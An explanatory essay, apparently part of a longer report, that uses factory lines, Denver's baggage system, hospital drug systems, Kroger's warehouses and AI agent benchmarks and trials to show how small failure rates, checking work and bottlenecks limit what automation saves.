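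Spare machines help even more. If either of two machines can do the job, both are down only 0.01% of the time, so a line of 20 such pairs would run 99.8% of the time. Few owners will buy two of every machine, but they may buy a second one for the worst station. If one station runs 90% of the time and the other nineteen run 99%, the whole line runs 74% of the time, and a second machine at the weak station raises that to 82%.

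A buffer is a stock of half-finished parts that lets one stretch of the line keep working while another is down. Without a buffer, the 20-station line runs 82% of the time. With a large enough buffer in the middle, its output approaches that of a ten-station line, about 90%. The stock has to last until the repair is done, so a factory that builds 5,000 cars a week around the clock, or one every two minutes, needs 30 cars' worth of parts to cover a one-hour stop. Those parts take up floor space and tie up money, and they can hide defects. If a machine starts bending brackets and the next station is 30 brackets behind, the factory may make 30 bad ones before anyone notices.

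### Tesla's Model 3 line

Tesla planned to automate steps that most carmakers leave to people, especially in final assembly. It promised to make 5,000 Model 3s a week by the end of 2017 and planned to reach 10,000 a week at some point in 2018. A plant in Nevada would make the battery packs, and a plant in Fremont, California, would build the cars. Tesla expected to make just over 1,500 Model 3s in the third quarter of 2017 but made 260. It moved the date for 5,000 a week to the end of March 2018 and then to the end of June. In the last week of March it built 2,020, about two-fifths of the target.

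Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, blamed part of the shortfall on too much automation. He told CBS in April 2018 that Tesla had built a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts" and had removed it because it did not work. In May he told investors about a robot that used a camera to place fibreglass mats on top of the battery packs. The robot kept stopping the line because it often misplaced the mats or failed to pick them up. Tesla eventually worked out that the car didn't need the mats, and it dropped both the mats and the robot. This was better than making the robot more reliable, because even a more reliable robot could still have stopped the line.

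Tesla also replaced some automated steps with manual or partly manual ones. In June it set up an extra assembly line, with far less automation than the main one, in a large tent outside the Fremont factory. The company credited this line with about a fifth of the cars built in the last week of the quarter. Tesla made 5,031 Model 3s that week, but averaged about 4,100 a week over the next three months, for a total of 53,239.

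In November 2017 Tesla named the automated line that assembled battery modules in Nevada as its main constraint. Musk said that a subcontractor had done its share so badly that Tesla had to redo the work. The line's problems don't show that people would have done better than robots. Tesla got more modules partly by adding manual work and partly by flying in a new automated line from its German engineering subsidiary. The usual account, that Tesla got its cars built by removing robots, omits that new line.

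New car lines also tend to start slowly, whether people or robots do the work. Tesla changed its equipment, staffing and number of assembly lines within a few months, so nobody can say how many of the additional 3,000 cars a week came from removing automation. Tesla's own account suggests that the shortfall came more from a few very bad stations than from many slightly imperfect ones. The product rule could also explain its size, since 91 stations that were each available 99% of the time would give 40% of full output, but Tesla has not published availability figures for its stations. General Motors had similar trouble with robot breakdowns in the 1980s.

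### Denver's baggage system

The automated baggage system at Denver International Airport had a long chain of steps and little slack. BAE Automated Systems built it for $193 million. According to MHL News' *New Inspiration From The Old Denver Airport Disaster*, the design had 3,500 carts that would pick up luggage while moving at 19 miles an hour. For each bag, a scanner had to read the label, a computer had to bring an empty cart to the right conveyor at the right moment, and a series of switches had to send the cart to the right place. If a bag went through 30 such steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, about 3% of bags would go astray.

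The real system did much worse in its tests. GAO's *New Denver Airport* (1994), a briefing report from the US Congress's audit office, describes bags that went into the wrong carts, travelled to the wrong places or fell out and jammed the track. Unlike a lost bag, a jam holds up every cart behind it.

In *The baggage system at Denver* (1994), Richard de Neufville, an engineer at MIT, argued that the difficulty lay in the design. He drew on theory and industrial experience, as well as on Denver, to show how hard it is to get acceptable performance from a new, complex system that runs close to its capacity. Queueing theory explains why. In the simplest model, with bags arriving at random at a single loading point, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the average loading time, where u is the share of time the point is busy. A bag waits on average for one loading time when the point is busy 50%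 of the time, four at 80% and 19 at 95%. Denver's loading points also shared one pool of carts, so a rush at one could leave another without empty carts and lengthen its queue.

The baggage system caused only part of the airport's delay. The Los Angeles Times' *Luggage System Lagging in Denver* reports that the city postponed the opening from October 1993 to December and then to March 1994 because of construction and training delays. After a day-long test of the baggage system went badly, a vice president of BAE said that the next date, in May, was also in serious doubt. The airport opened in February 1995, 16 months late.

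For most of that time Denver had no backup baggage system. Westword's *CRASH AND CARRY* pointed out before the opening that there was no backup if the computer network failed, and that only one of the first four known tests had gone well. The city then paid for a conventional baggage system, which GAO priced at about $51 million, just over a quarter of what the automated system cost. Buying it at the start, as de Neufville recommended to other airports, would have been cheap insurance.

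De Neufville expected United Airlines to get the automated system working by making it much less ambitious, and United did. MHL News reports that the system shrank to 400 carts, which carried only United's outbound bags. United gave it up in 2005 and switched to manual handling. The New York Times reported that the airline had tried using workers to move transfer bags that summer and had mishandled far fewer bags in July than a year earlier. The workers carried hand-held scanners, which gave managers better information than the designers of the automated system could have imagined. So manual handling had improved since the automated system was designed to replace it.

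### Succeeding every time

The same arithmetic applies when an AI agent has to do a task correctly every time. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%. A tester can run a task repeatedly and estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With six successes in eight runs, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimated pass^2 is 54%.

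Averages over many tasks fall more slowly than this, because agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had even odds on the mixed tasks, it would succeed on 50% of all attempts, and its pass^8 would be about 33%, compared with the 0.4% you get by raising 50% to the eighth power.

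For a buyer, it is mostly good news when an agent always fails on the same tasks. If the company can find out which third of its tasks the agent always gets right, it can hand those over and keep the rest. It cannot do that with an agent that fails half the time at random. A single pass rate doesn't distinguish between the two agents, so *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports an agent's consistency, predictability and robustness separately from its accuracy.

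### A half-life for AI agents

The product rule can also be applied within a single long task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, counting the minutes a skilled person would need. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, reasoned that a long task is a chain of smaller ones and that failing any of them fails the whole. The chance of success then halves with every additional stretch of a fixed length, as the amount of a radioactive material does:

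chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the agent's half-life, which is its 50% time horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The time horizon for any other success rate p is h × ln(p)/ln(0.5).

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the 50% horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, on new software tasks with checkable answers. For an agent with that horizon, Ord's formula gives:

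| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 27 hours |
| 80% | about 1/3 | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 2.3 minutes |

On this model, an agent that succeeds half the time on jobs that take a skilled person 27 hours, or more than three working days, would be 99% reliable only on jobs of less than half an hour. Both figures are correct, but a vendor is more likely to advertise the 27 hours.

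METR's 80% horizons are shorter than the formula predicts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found them to be roughly a fifth as long as the 50% horizons. The table shows four agents. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord, those for o3 and GPT-5 from METR results quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and those for Claude Opus 4.6 from METR's February 2026 estimates.

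| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, Ord's formula | 80% horizon, METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min |

The error is small for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than fourfold for Opus 4.6, but the last row is the least certain. METR corrected a mistake in its method in March 2026, and Ajeya Cotra, who works there, gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She explains that the old tests had few tasks long enough for such a strong model. If the ratios in the table carried over to METR's newer tasks, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon between two and seven hours, instead of nearly nine.

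METR estimates these horizons by fitting a smooth curve to an agent's results on tasks of different lengths and finding where the curve crosses 50% or 80%. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because that would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Task lengths are measured by how long people take, and those times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in these times as large as the normal spread between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but would hardly affect how fast the horizons are doubling.

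### Why the half-life model fails

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate after a new analysis of METR's data found that a falling rate fitted every model better. With a typical value from that analysis, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about four hours and a 99% horizon of only about a minute and a half. METR's own type of curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", although much useful work needs that level of reliability.

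A falling failure rate could mean that agents make fewer mistakes as they settle into a task, or just that some tasks are harder than others. If an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of its tasks and ten hours on the rest, its overall success rate is 74% on 20-minute tasks, 53% on one-hour tasks and 25% on ten-hour tasks. A constant rate that gave 53% at one hour would give only 0.2% at ten. The agent's failure rate never changes during any task, but the curve flattens because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easier kind. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of the kinds METR and Ord used cannot rule out a constant failure rate within each task, or even a rising one.

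The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as task length goes from two minutes to 30. It rises steadily after that, so moving from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks is much harder for an agent than moving from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones.

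Agents can also notice and repair their own errors, which a jammed robot usually can't. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins the task, it completes 37% of hundred-step tasks when it corrects none of its mistakes, 61% when it corrects half, and 90% when it corrects nine in ten. Correcting half the mistakes therefore helps as much as making half as many. Ord noticed that people's success rates decline more slowly with task length than his formula predicts, and suggested that people may be better at fixing earlier mistakes, although a mixture of stronger and weaker workers would produce the same pattern.

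A longer task can make the individual steps harder too. Zhao gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, a chain of simple sums in which each answer fed into the next. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to 48 steps. In a repeat of the experiment, most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. A second small model showed an even larger drop. These were arithmetic exercises without tools, so the effect on commercial agents could be much smaller. Still, a buyer who uses an agent's error rate on short tasks to calculate its success rate on long ones may overestimate it.

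When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and set the remaining 24 steps as a new task, the model's error rate fell back to about that of the short task. An agent's owner could similarly split a long job at points where a person or a program can check the work so far, much as a factory inspects parts before they go into a buffer. This only works if the checker can tell whether a half-finished job is right. That is easy for a chain of sums, but errors in a half-written contract or a partly rebuilt program may not show until somebody tries to use it.

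## The work that automation leaves to people

When a person checks an agent's work partway through a long job, the result is more reliable, but the time spent checking has to be subtracted from any estimate of labour saved. Operators of automated plants have done similar work for decades, watching machines and stepping in when the machines fail, and it can be harder than the work that was automated.

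### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge of University College London examined the jobs of people who run automated process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks". These tasks include checking that the machinery works properly and taking over when it doesn't.

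Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner keeps overshooting. An operator who has only watched for years may have become a beginner again. The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Before automation, operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to find out, but an emergency leaves no time for that. Something has usually gone wrong by the time the operator takes over, so the job requires more skill than ordinary manual control.

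Watching is also difficult. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert them, but somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks, and frequent false alarms, like those for sepsis, create more checking. Some plants made operators keep a written log to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is also poorly placed to judge those decisions.

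Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) recommended a short period of manual control in each shift, practice on simulators, and machines that fail obviously. It added that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

The paper is an argument based on earlier studies and includes no estimate of how much the leftover work costs. Parts of it also apply poorly to offices, because a lawyer checking an agent's draft contract usually has hours to think, whereas a pilot may have seconds. But lawyers can lose skills and attention too.

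### Net time saved

Whether automation saves labour depends on how much new work comes with it:

net time saved = time no longer spent on the task − (time preparing + time checking + time repairing)

Suppose a clerk processes 100 invoices a day. Ninety are routine and take four minutes each, and ten are awkward and take 24 minutes each, for a total of 600 minutes. The company buys an agent that gets only the routine invoices right. The clerk doesn't know in advance which invoices the agent got wrong, so she checks all 100.

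| Change in the clerk's work | Minutes a day |
|---|---|
| No longer processing 90 routine invoices | 360 saved |
| Preparing files and instructions | 30 added |
| Checking 100 results, two minutes each | 200 added |
| Undoing ten wrong results, five minutes each | 50 added |
| Net time saved | 80 |

The clerk still has to process the ten awkward invoices herself. The agent handles 90% of cases but saves only 13% of her time. If each check took 2.8 minutes instead of two, the agent would save her nothing. Even without any checking or repairs, the saving could not exceed 60%, because the awkward invoices already took up 40% of her day.

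The agent would be much more useful if it recognised the awkward invoices and passed them on untouched. If the clerk had good reason to trust it to do this, she could stop checking the rest and save 330 minutes, or 55% of her time. An agent that got 95 invoices right but still needed every result checked would save her only about 38%.

The formula doesn't measure quality. A clerk can save time by only glancing at the results, and the company may not find out for months how many errors she missed.

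### New risks in drug orders

Many experts expected computerised drug ordering to prevent prescribing errors, such as those caused by bad handwriting. Earlier studies had reported that it reduced medication errors by 17% to 81%. In *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005) looked instead for errors that the software made more likely. Ross Koppel, a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his team observed and interviewed staff at a 750-bed teaching hospital. They also surveyed 261 junior doctors, 88% of those who regularly ordered drugs on the system.

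The study found 22 kinds of error risk. For example, the screen listed drugs in the sizes that the pharmacy stocked, so a drug with a usual dose of 20 or 30 mg might appear as 10 mg. Some doctors took this for the normal dose. In the previous three months, 73% of the doctors surveyed had used the display to work out a low dose of a drug they seldom prescribed.

The software also created risks by splitting up work. Ordering a new dose and cancelling the old one were separate steps, and a doctor who forgot the second could leave the patient on both. Seeing all of one patient's drugs could take 20 screens. Approval for antibiotics generally ran out after three days, but the reminder was a sticker on the paper chart, and doctors mostly ordered drugs from the electronic chart. In the survey, 83% of respondents had seen a gap in a patient's antibiotics because nobody renewed the approval in time.

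Koppel and colleagues somewhat overstated how widespread the risks were. They wrote in their abstract that three-quarters of the doctors had observed each risk, but their table covers only eight of the risks, and the share of doctors who had observed each one ranges from about half to over 90%.

The study didn't count errors that reached patients or compare the software with paper. Pharmacists reviewed every order and rejected about 4%, so they probably caught some of the mistakes. American Medical News (2005) reports that critics objected to the choice of system, which dated from the late 1960s and which the hospital no longer used. But the system had once held as much as 60% of the market. *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports*, a later analysis of 2,522 real medication errors, also found some of the same problems. The errors connected with ordering software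 commonly involved wrong doses and duplicate orders.

### Why nurses worked around bar codes

Bar-code checks reverse the arrangement that worried Bainbridge, because the computer checks the nurse's work. The nurse scans the drug's package and the patient's wristband, and the computer warns of any mismatch with the doctor's order. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied these checks at five American hospitals and identified 15 types of workaround (unofficial ways to get the job done) and 31 probable causes.

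In one workaround, nurses scanned a copy of the patient's bar code, stuck to a doorframe or cart or hung from a belt, instead of the wristband. The computer then confirmed that the drug was right for the patient whose code was scanned, even if the nurse was standing beside someone else. Nurses did this because patients chewed, soaked or lost their wristbands, and because scanning a wristband could wake the patient. Some computer carts were also too big for patients' rooms or had to stay plugged into a hallway outlet.

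Another workaround was to scan drugs for several patients in advance and carry them all on one cart. Lichtner and Dowding explain in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration* that the check can prevent errors only if the nurse completes it for one patient at a time, before giving the drug. Otherwise the nurse may mix up drugs that have already passed the scan. But the official method could mean a separate trip to the supply room for each patient, which is hard for a nurse who is already behind.

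Hospitals caused some of the problems themselves. In some cases, a label reminding nurses to scan the bar code covered the bar code. Koppel and colleagues concluded that none of the workarounds were malicious and that more rules might not reduce them.

During one month at four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of the drugs they gave and for 4.2% of the patient checks. About 60% of the patient overrides were due to missing or unreadable wristbands, and another 22% to flat batteries or other equipment failures. Many workarounds don't appear in the override logs, because a nurse who scans a copied bar code doesn't need to override anything.

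Direct observation found far more workarounds. Between 2014 and 2016, pharmacy students accompanied 272 nurses at four Dutch hospitals without telling them exactly what was being recorded. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) reports that the nurses used at least one workaround in 3,633 of the 5,793 times they gave a drug, or 62.7%. An earlier paper on the same observations gives 66%.

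Workload seems to have mattered more than inexperience. The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high when nurses had six or more patients each as when they had five or fewer, and 3.6 times as high on the evening round as on the early morning one. The nurses' experience made no significant difference.

Medication errors were also more common when nurses used workarounds. *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018) found that the odds of an error were about three times as high in these cases. For example, if 10% of administrations without a workaround contained an error, about 25% of those with a workaround would.

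The workarounds may not have caused all of those extra errors. In 78% of the errors the patient didn't receive a prescribed drug, and an overworked nurse might both skip a scan and forget a dose. The study's protocol, *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2017), lists the factors the researchers planned to adjust for. The list doesn't include the number of patients per nurse, which was strongly linked to workarounds.

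Bar codes still seem to have made patients safer. In earlier studies pooled in the protocol, the share of drug administrations with an error fell from 14.4% to 9.9% after hospitals introduced the checks. At Koppel's four hospitals, 23,828 warnings in one year apparently led staff to switch to a different drug or patient. The effect on nurses' time is less clear. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of interviews and observations in hospitals, found reports both that the extra steps slowed the work and that the system saved time compared with paper.

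### Programmers who thought they were faster

Timing whole tasks with and without AI covers every part of the net-time formula at once. Becker, Rush and colleagues did this in a randomised trial for METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They listed their tasks in advance, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

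Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. A company that asked its staff how much time AI saved them could therefore have recorded a large saving when the work had taken longer. Experts' predictions were even further off, at a 39% saving from those in economics and 38% from those in machine learning.

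Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing instructions, waiting and reviewing the results. They accepted less than 44% of what the AI produced. Reviewing and cleaning up its output took 9% of their time, and waiting for it took 4%.

The slowdown was larger on tasks that the programmers knew well. This makes sense because an expert who already knows the fix has little time to save and still has to check the AI's version. Bainbridge had cited a similar result from 1980, in which a computer aid worsened performance because operators still made the decisions themselves and had the added work of checking the computer.

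Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from the result. The projects were large and old, with more than a million lines of code on average, and much of what a programmer needed to know wasn't written down. They thought AI might well save time on new projects or unfamiliar code.

In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The original group's tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new group's took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out a slowdown, and METR considers both unreliable.

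The main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged people too. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

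Leaving out such tasks can hide a large benefit. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total by 47%, from 38 hours to 20. If the programmer withholds the last task, the experiment shows no benefit.

Measuring time had also become harder, because some programmers worked on something else while an agent ran. Based on its conversations with participants, METR thinks AI was probably saving programmers more time by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much.

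Agents can complete far longer tasks now than they could during the first trial, so the 19% slowdown is a poor estimate of what programmers would experience today. Experienced programmers also misjudged their own speed. That finding depends less on the model, so it is a better reason for companies to measure how long the work takes. More capable agents also produce more code for people to review, and reviewing it can limit how much a team releases.

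### When human checking is good design

Companies often limit how much their agents do without human involvement. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which surveyed 306 practitioners and included 20 in-depth interviews with teams that had deployed agents, found that most agents take no more than ten steps before a person intervenes. It also found that teams made their agents reliable mainly through the design of the whole system, and much less through better algorithms. Today's agents may run for longer, but the survey shows how companies dealt with unreliable ones.

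Some of these interventions should not count as failures. Because small failure rates add up over a long task, a check every ten steps can stop an agent from building on an early mistake. Factories also employ inspectors, even when their machines work.

This defence is strongest when checking is much quicker than doing the work and mistakes are easy to see. A person can tell at a glance whether an agent has booked the right train, but may need almost as long to check a legal argument as to write one. The harm a mistake could do matters too. A hospital may reasonably accept a check that saves no time if it prevents patients from getting the wrong drug.

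Checking also gets less effective as mistakes become rarer. If an agent gets one invoice in a thousand wrong, a clerk who checks 100 a day will come across a mistake about once every two weeks. She would probably stop looking closely long before then, although the checks would still take more than three hours of her day. A program could compare each invoice with the original order without becoming less reliable over time, and she could spend her time on the cases it flagged. Inserting deliberate mistakes might keep her alert, but Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a computer when someone artificially raises its failure rate.

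Whether the clerk's 200 minutes of checking count as a shortfall depends on what the seller promised. They are part of the product if the seller offered a tool that drafts invoices for her to approve, but part of the deployment gap if the seller promised that the tool would do 90% of her work.

The clerk in the first example would at least stay in practice, because she would still process ten awkward invoices a day. If a better agent left her only one a month, the company would save far more time but would have to give her another way to keep up her skill.

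## Why speeding up one step may not improve the result

If a manager approves payments only on Fridays, an AI agent that processes invoices could save a clerk most of her day without getting any supplier paid sooner. The approval is a bottleneck, a step that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become.

### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. His argument gives a formula for any job whose steps follow one another:

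overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the step's share of the total time and s is how many times faster the step becomes. Suppose a step takes three hours of a ten-hour job. Making it ten times faster cuts the step to 18 minutes and the job to 7.3 hours, so the whole job is only about 1.37 times faster.

| Step's share of total time | Overall speed-up if the step is twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
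|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

The law assumes that the other steps stay the same. If the faster step creates an extra hour of checking, the ten-hour job takes 8.3 hours and the speed-up drops to 1.2.

When different people do the steps at the same time, output depends on the slowest step. Suppose a team's programmers write ten changes a week and its reviewers can check 12. If an AI agent doubles the writing to 20, the team can still release only 12 a week, two more than before, and the other eight join a queue for review. After ten weeks, 80 changes are waiting, which is nearly seven weeks of work for the reviewers.

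### Kroger's robotic warehouses

In 2018 Kroger, the largest supermarket company in the United States, agreed to build automated warehouses for online orders with Ocado, the British company that makes the robots. Kroger aimed to open 20, and the warehouses cost more than it expected, according to RetailWire's *Has Kroger Discovered the Limits of Automated Warehouses*. TTNews' *Ocado Gets $350 Million From Kroger for Warehouse Closures* reports that Kroger opened eight.

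In an Ocado warehouse, crates of groceries sit in deep stacks beneath a grid of rails. Wheeled robots run along the rails, lift out the crates needed for each order and bring them to stations where people or robotic arms pick the items. This saves workers from walking the aisles. Vans then deliver the orders, though a truck first takes those for distant customers to a smaller depot.

Kroger began to scale back in March 2024, when it closed depots in Austin, San Antonio and Miami. Value The Markets' *Kroger is closing 3 of its e-commerce fulfillment facilities* reports that the two Texas depots received their orders from the Dallas warehouse, and the Miami depot from a warehouse in Groveland, near Orlando. Each depot was roughly 200 miles or more by road from its warehouse. The Austin and Miami depots had been open for only about a year.

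In September 2025 Ron Sargent, Kroger's interim chief executive, announced a site-by-site review of the network and said Kroger would rely more on its stores to fill online orders, as Supply Chain Dive reported. On 18 November Kroger said it would close three of the eight warehouses in January 2026: Groveland, Frederick in Maryland and Pleasant Prairie in Wisconsin. It expected a charge of about $2.6 billion and hoped to raise its e-commerce profit by $400 million.

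The Packer's *Kroger Aims to Increase E-Commerce Profitability by $400M* reports that Kroger attributed the $2.6 billion charge both to closing three warehouses and to the automated network's failure to meet financial expectations, so the figure is not the cost of the three warehouses alone. Much of such a charge is usually a reduction in the recorded value of assets the company has already paid for. Chain Store Age says it is unclear whether the total includes the cash that Kroger then agreed to pay Ocado.

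According to Ocado Group's *Update on Kroger Partnership* (2025), that payment of $350 million compensated Ocado for the three closures and for Kroger's decision to cancel a warehouse in Charlotte, North Carolina, which was due to open in 2026. Grocery Dive reports that Kroger also planned to close a depot in Nashville and lay off 132 workers. Five warehouses stayed open, in Monroe (Ohio), Dallas, Atlanta, Denver and Detroit, and Kroger still planned to open one in Phoenix.

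### What went wrong

Kroger's decisions suggest that slow robots, the most obvious explanation, were not the main problem. The company kept five warehouses that use Ocado's robots and ordered more capacity for Detroit, which would make little sense if the robots were too slow everywhere. In its announcement, Ocado credits its newest equipment with "significant increases in productivity" but gives no picking speeds, so outsiders can't check the claim.

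A shortage of orders better explains the three closures. RetailWire reports that Kroger will keep using automated warehouses in places with denser demand. Ocado expected the closures to cost it about $50 million in fees in its 2026 financial year, or roughly $17 million a warehouse. It described the compensation as mainly a replacement for "future capacity fees". If a fee of that size is fixed, it comes to about $8 an order at 40,000 orders a week and $16 at 20,000, however fast the robots work.

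Distance probably made the shortage of orders worse. A warehouse with too few orders nearby can deliver further away, but its drivers then spend more of each shift on the road. Suppose a van and driver cost $320 a shift. If longer drives cut the number of deliveries from 20 to ten, the cost of each rises from $16 to $32. If picking an order by hand costs $6 and robots halve that, the $3 saved covers less than a fifth of the extra delivery cost.

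Kroger's supermarkets are already close to its customers, so filling orders there shortens the drive and needs no new building. The company also expanded its partnerships with the delivery services Instacart and DoorDash, according to Bloomberg's *Kroger to Close Delivery Centers, Take $2.6 Billion Hit* (2025). Customers can get their groceries sooner from a supermarket even if its staff pick more slowly than warehouse robots.

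According to an automated news summary by AllMind AI, advisers and Kroger executives gave a similar explanation, that each area had too few orders and delivery distances were long. Working out how much each factor contributed would require cost and order figures for every site.

Ocado's robots seem to do better where demand is strong. Its British online supermarket, Ocado Retail, handled 554,000 orders a week in the first half of 2026, 12.8% more than a year earlier, according to Retail Times' *Ocado Retail gains momentum, but investors remain skeptical, says GlobalData* (2026). The supermarket's revenue rose 15.1% to £1.76 billion, although revenue doesn't show whether the warehouses earn back what they cost.

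In July 2026 Ocado Group (2026) announced a warehouse for a European retailer, which expects to fill just over half of the building's capacity on opening by moving its existing online orders there. Kroger had no comparable base of orders in Florida, where it had almost no supermarkets.

Kroger's online business has improved since the closures. Grocery Dive's *Kroger’s comp sales underwhelm as Foran focuses on store improvements* (2026) reported in June that the business had made its first profit. Digital Commerce 360 reports a second profitable quarter, to 15 August, with online sales up 20% on the year before. The closures may have been right, but these profits don't prove it, because they include earnings from Kroger's fast-growing advertising business, and the write-down may also have raised them by reducing Kroger's annual depreciation.

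### Much more code, slightly more software

Software also passes through several stages before anyone uses it. A programmer writes lines of code in files, saves related changes as a "commit", and submits one or more commits for review as a "pull request". The team packages the accepted changes into a release that users can install.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how AI affected each stage, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier. Comparing them with current developers could have hidden part of the effect, because many current developers may use AI privately.

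The study covered three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that a programmer supervises; and agents that work alone and return a finished pull request. The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | All three kinds combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | about 1,630% |
| Files | 51% | 187% | 290% |
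| Commits | 36% | 109% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 30% |

The 180% figure adds the effect on people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 to the effects on people who adopted agents in 2025, so it was not measured in any single group of developers. It also averages each person's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 50 to 100. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers but by 62% among the most active.

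People may also adopt a tool when they are about to be busy. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who had started using Docker, a software packaging tool without AI. These developers' commits settled about 23% higher, which is far below the effect of agents on commits but close to the effect of agents on releases.

The pattern still fits a bottleneck, since AI helps most with writing code and people still have to review, combine and release it. Demirer and colleagues describe the stages with a formula. If the output of one stage is multiplied by A, the output of the next is multiplied by:

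(0.75 × A^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. From that increase, the formula predicts 54% more files and, when applied again at each later stage, 9% more releases. The measured increases were 51% for files and 10% for releases. Even with unlimited code, the formula limits the increase in files to 59%. With other settings, the model has the same ceiling as Amdahl's law, 1/(1 − p), where p is the fraction of the original time spent on the part that is sped up.

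The researchers chose the model's two settings to fit these same results, so the close match is not independent evidence for the model. When they applied it to supervised agents, it predicted much smaller increases in files, commits and pull requests than they had measured. They think the measured increases were larger because agents also help with the later stages. If so, the bottleneck may keep moving as agents improve.

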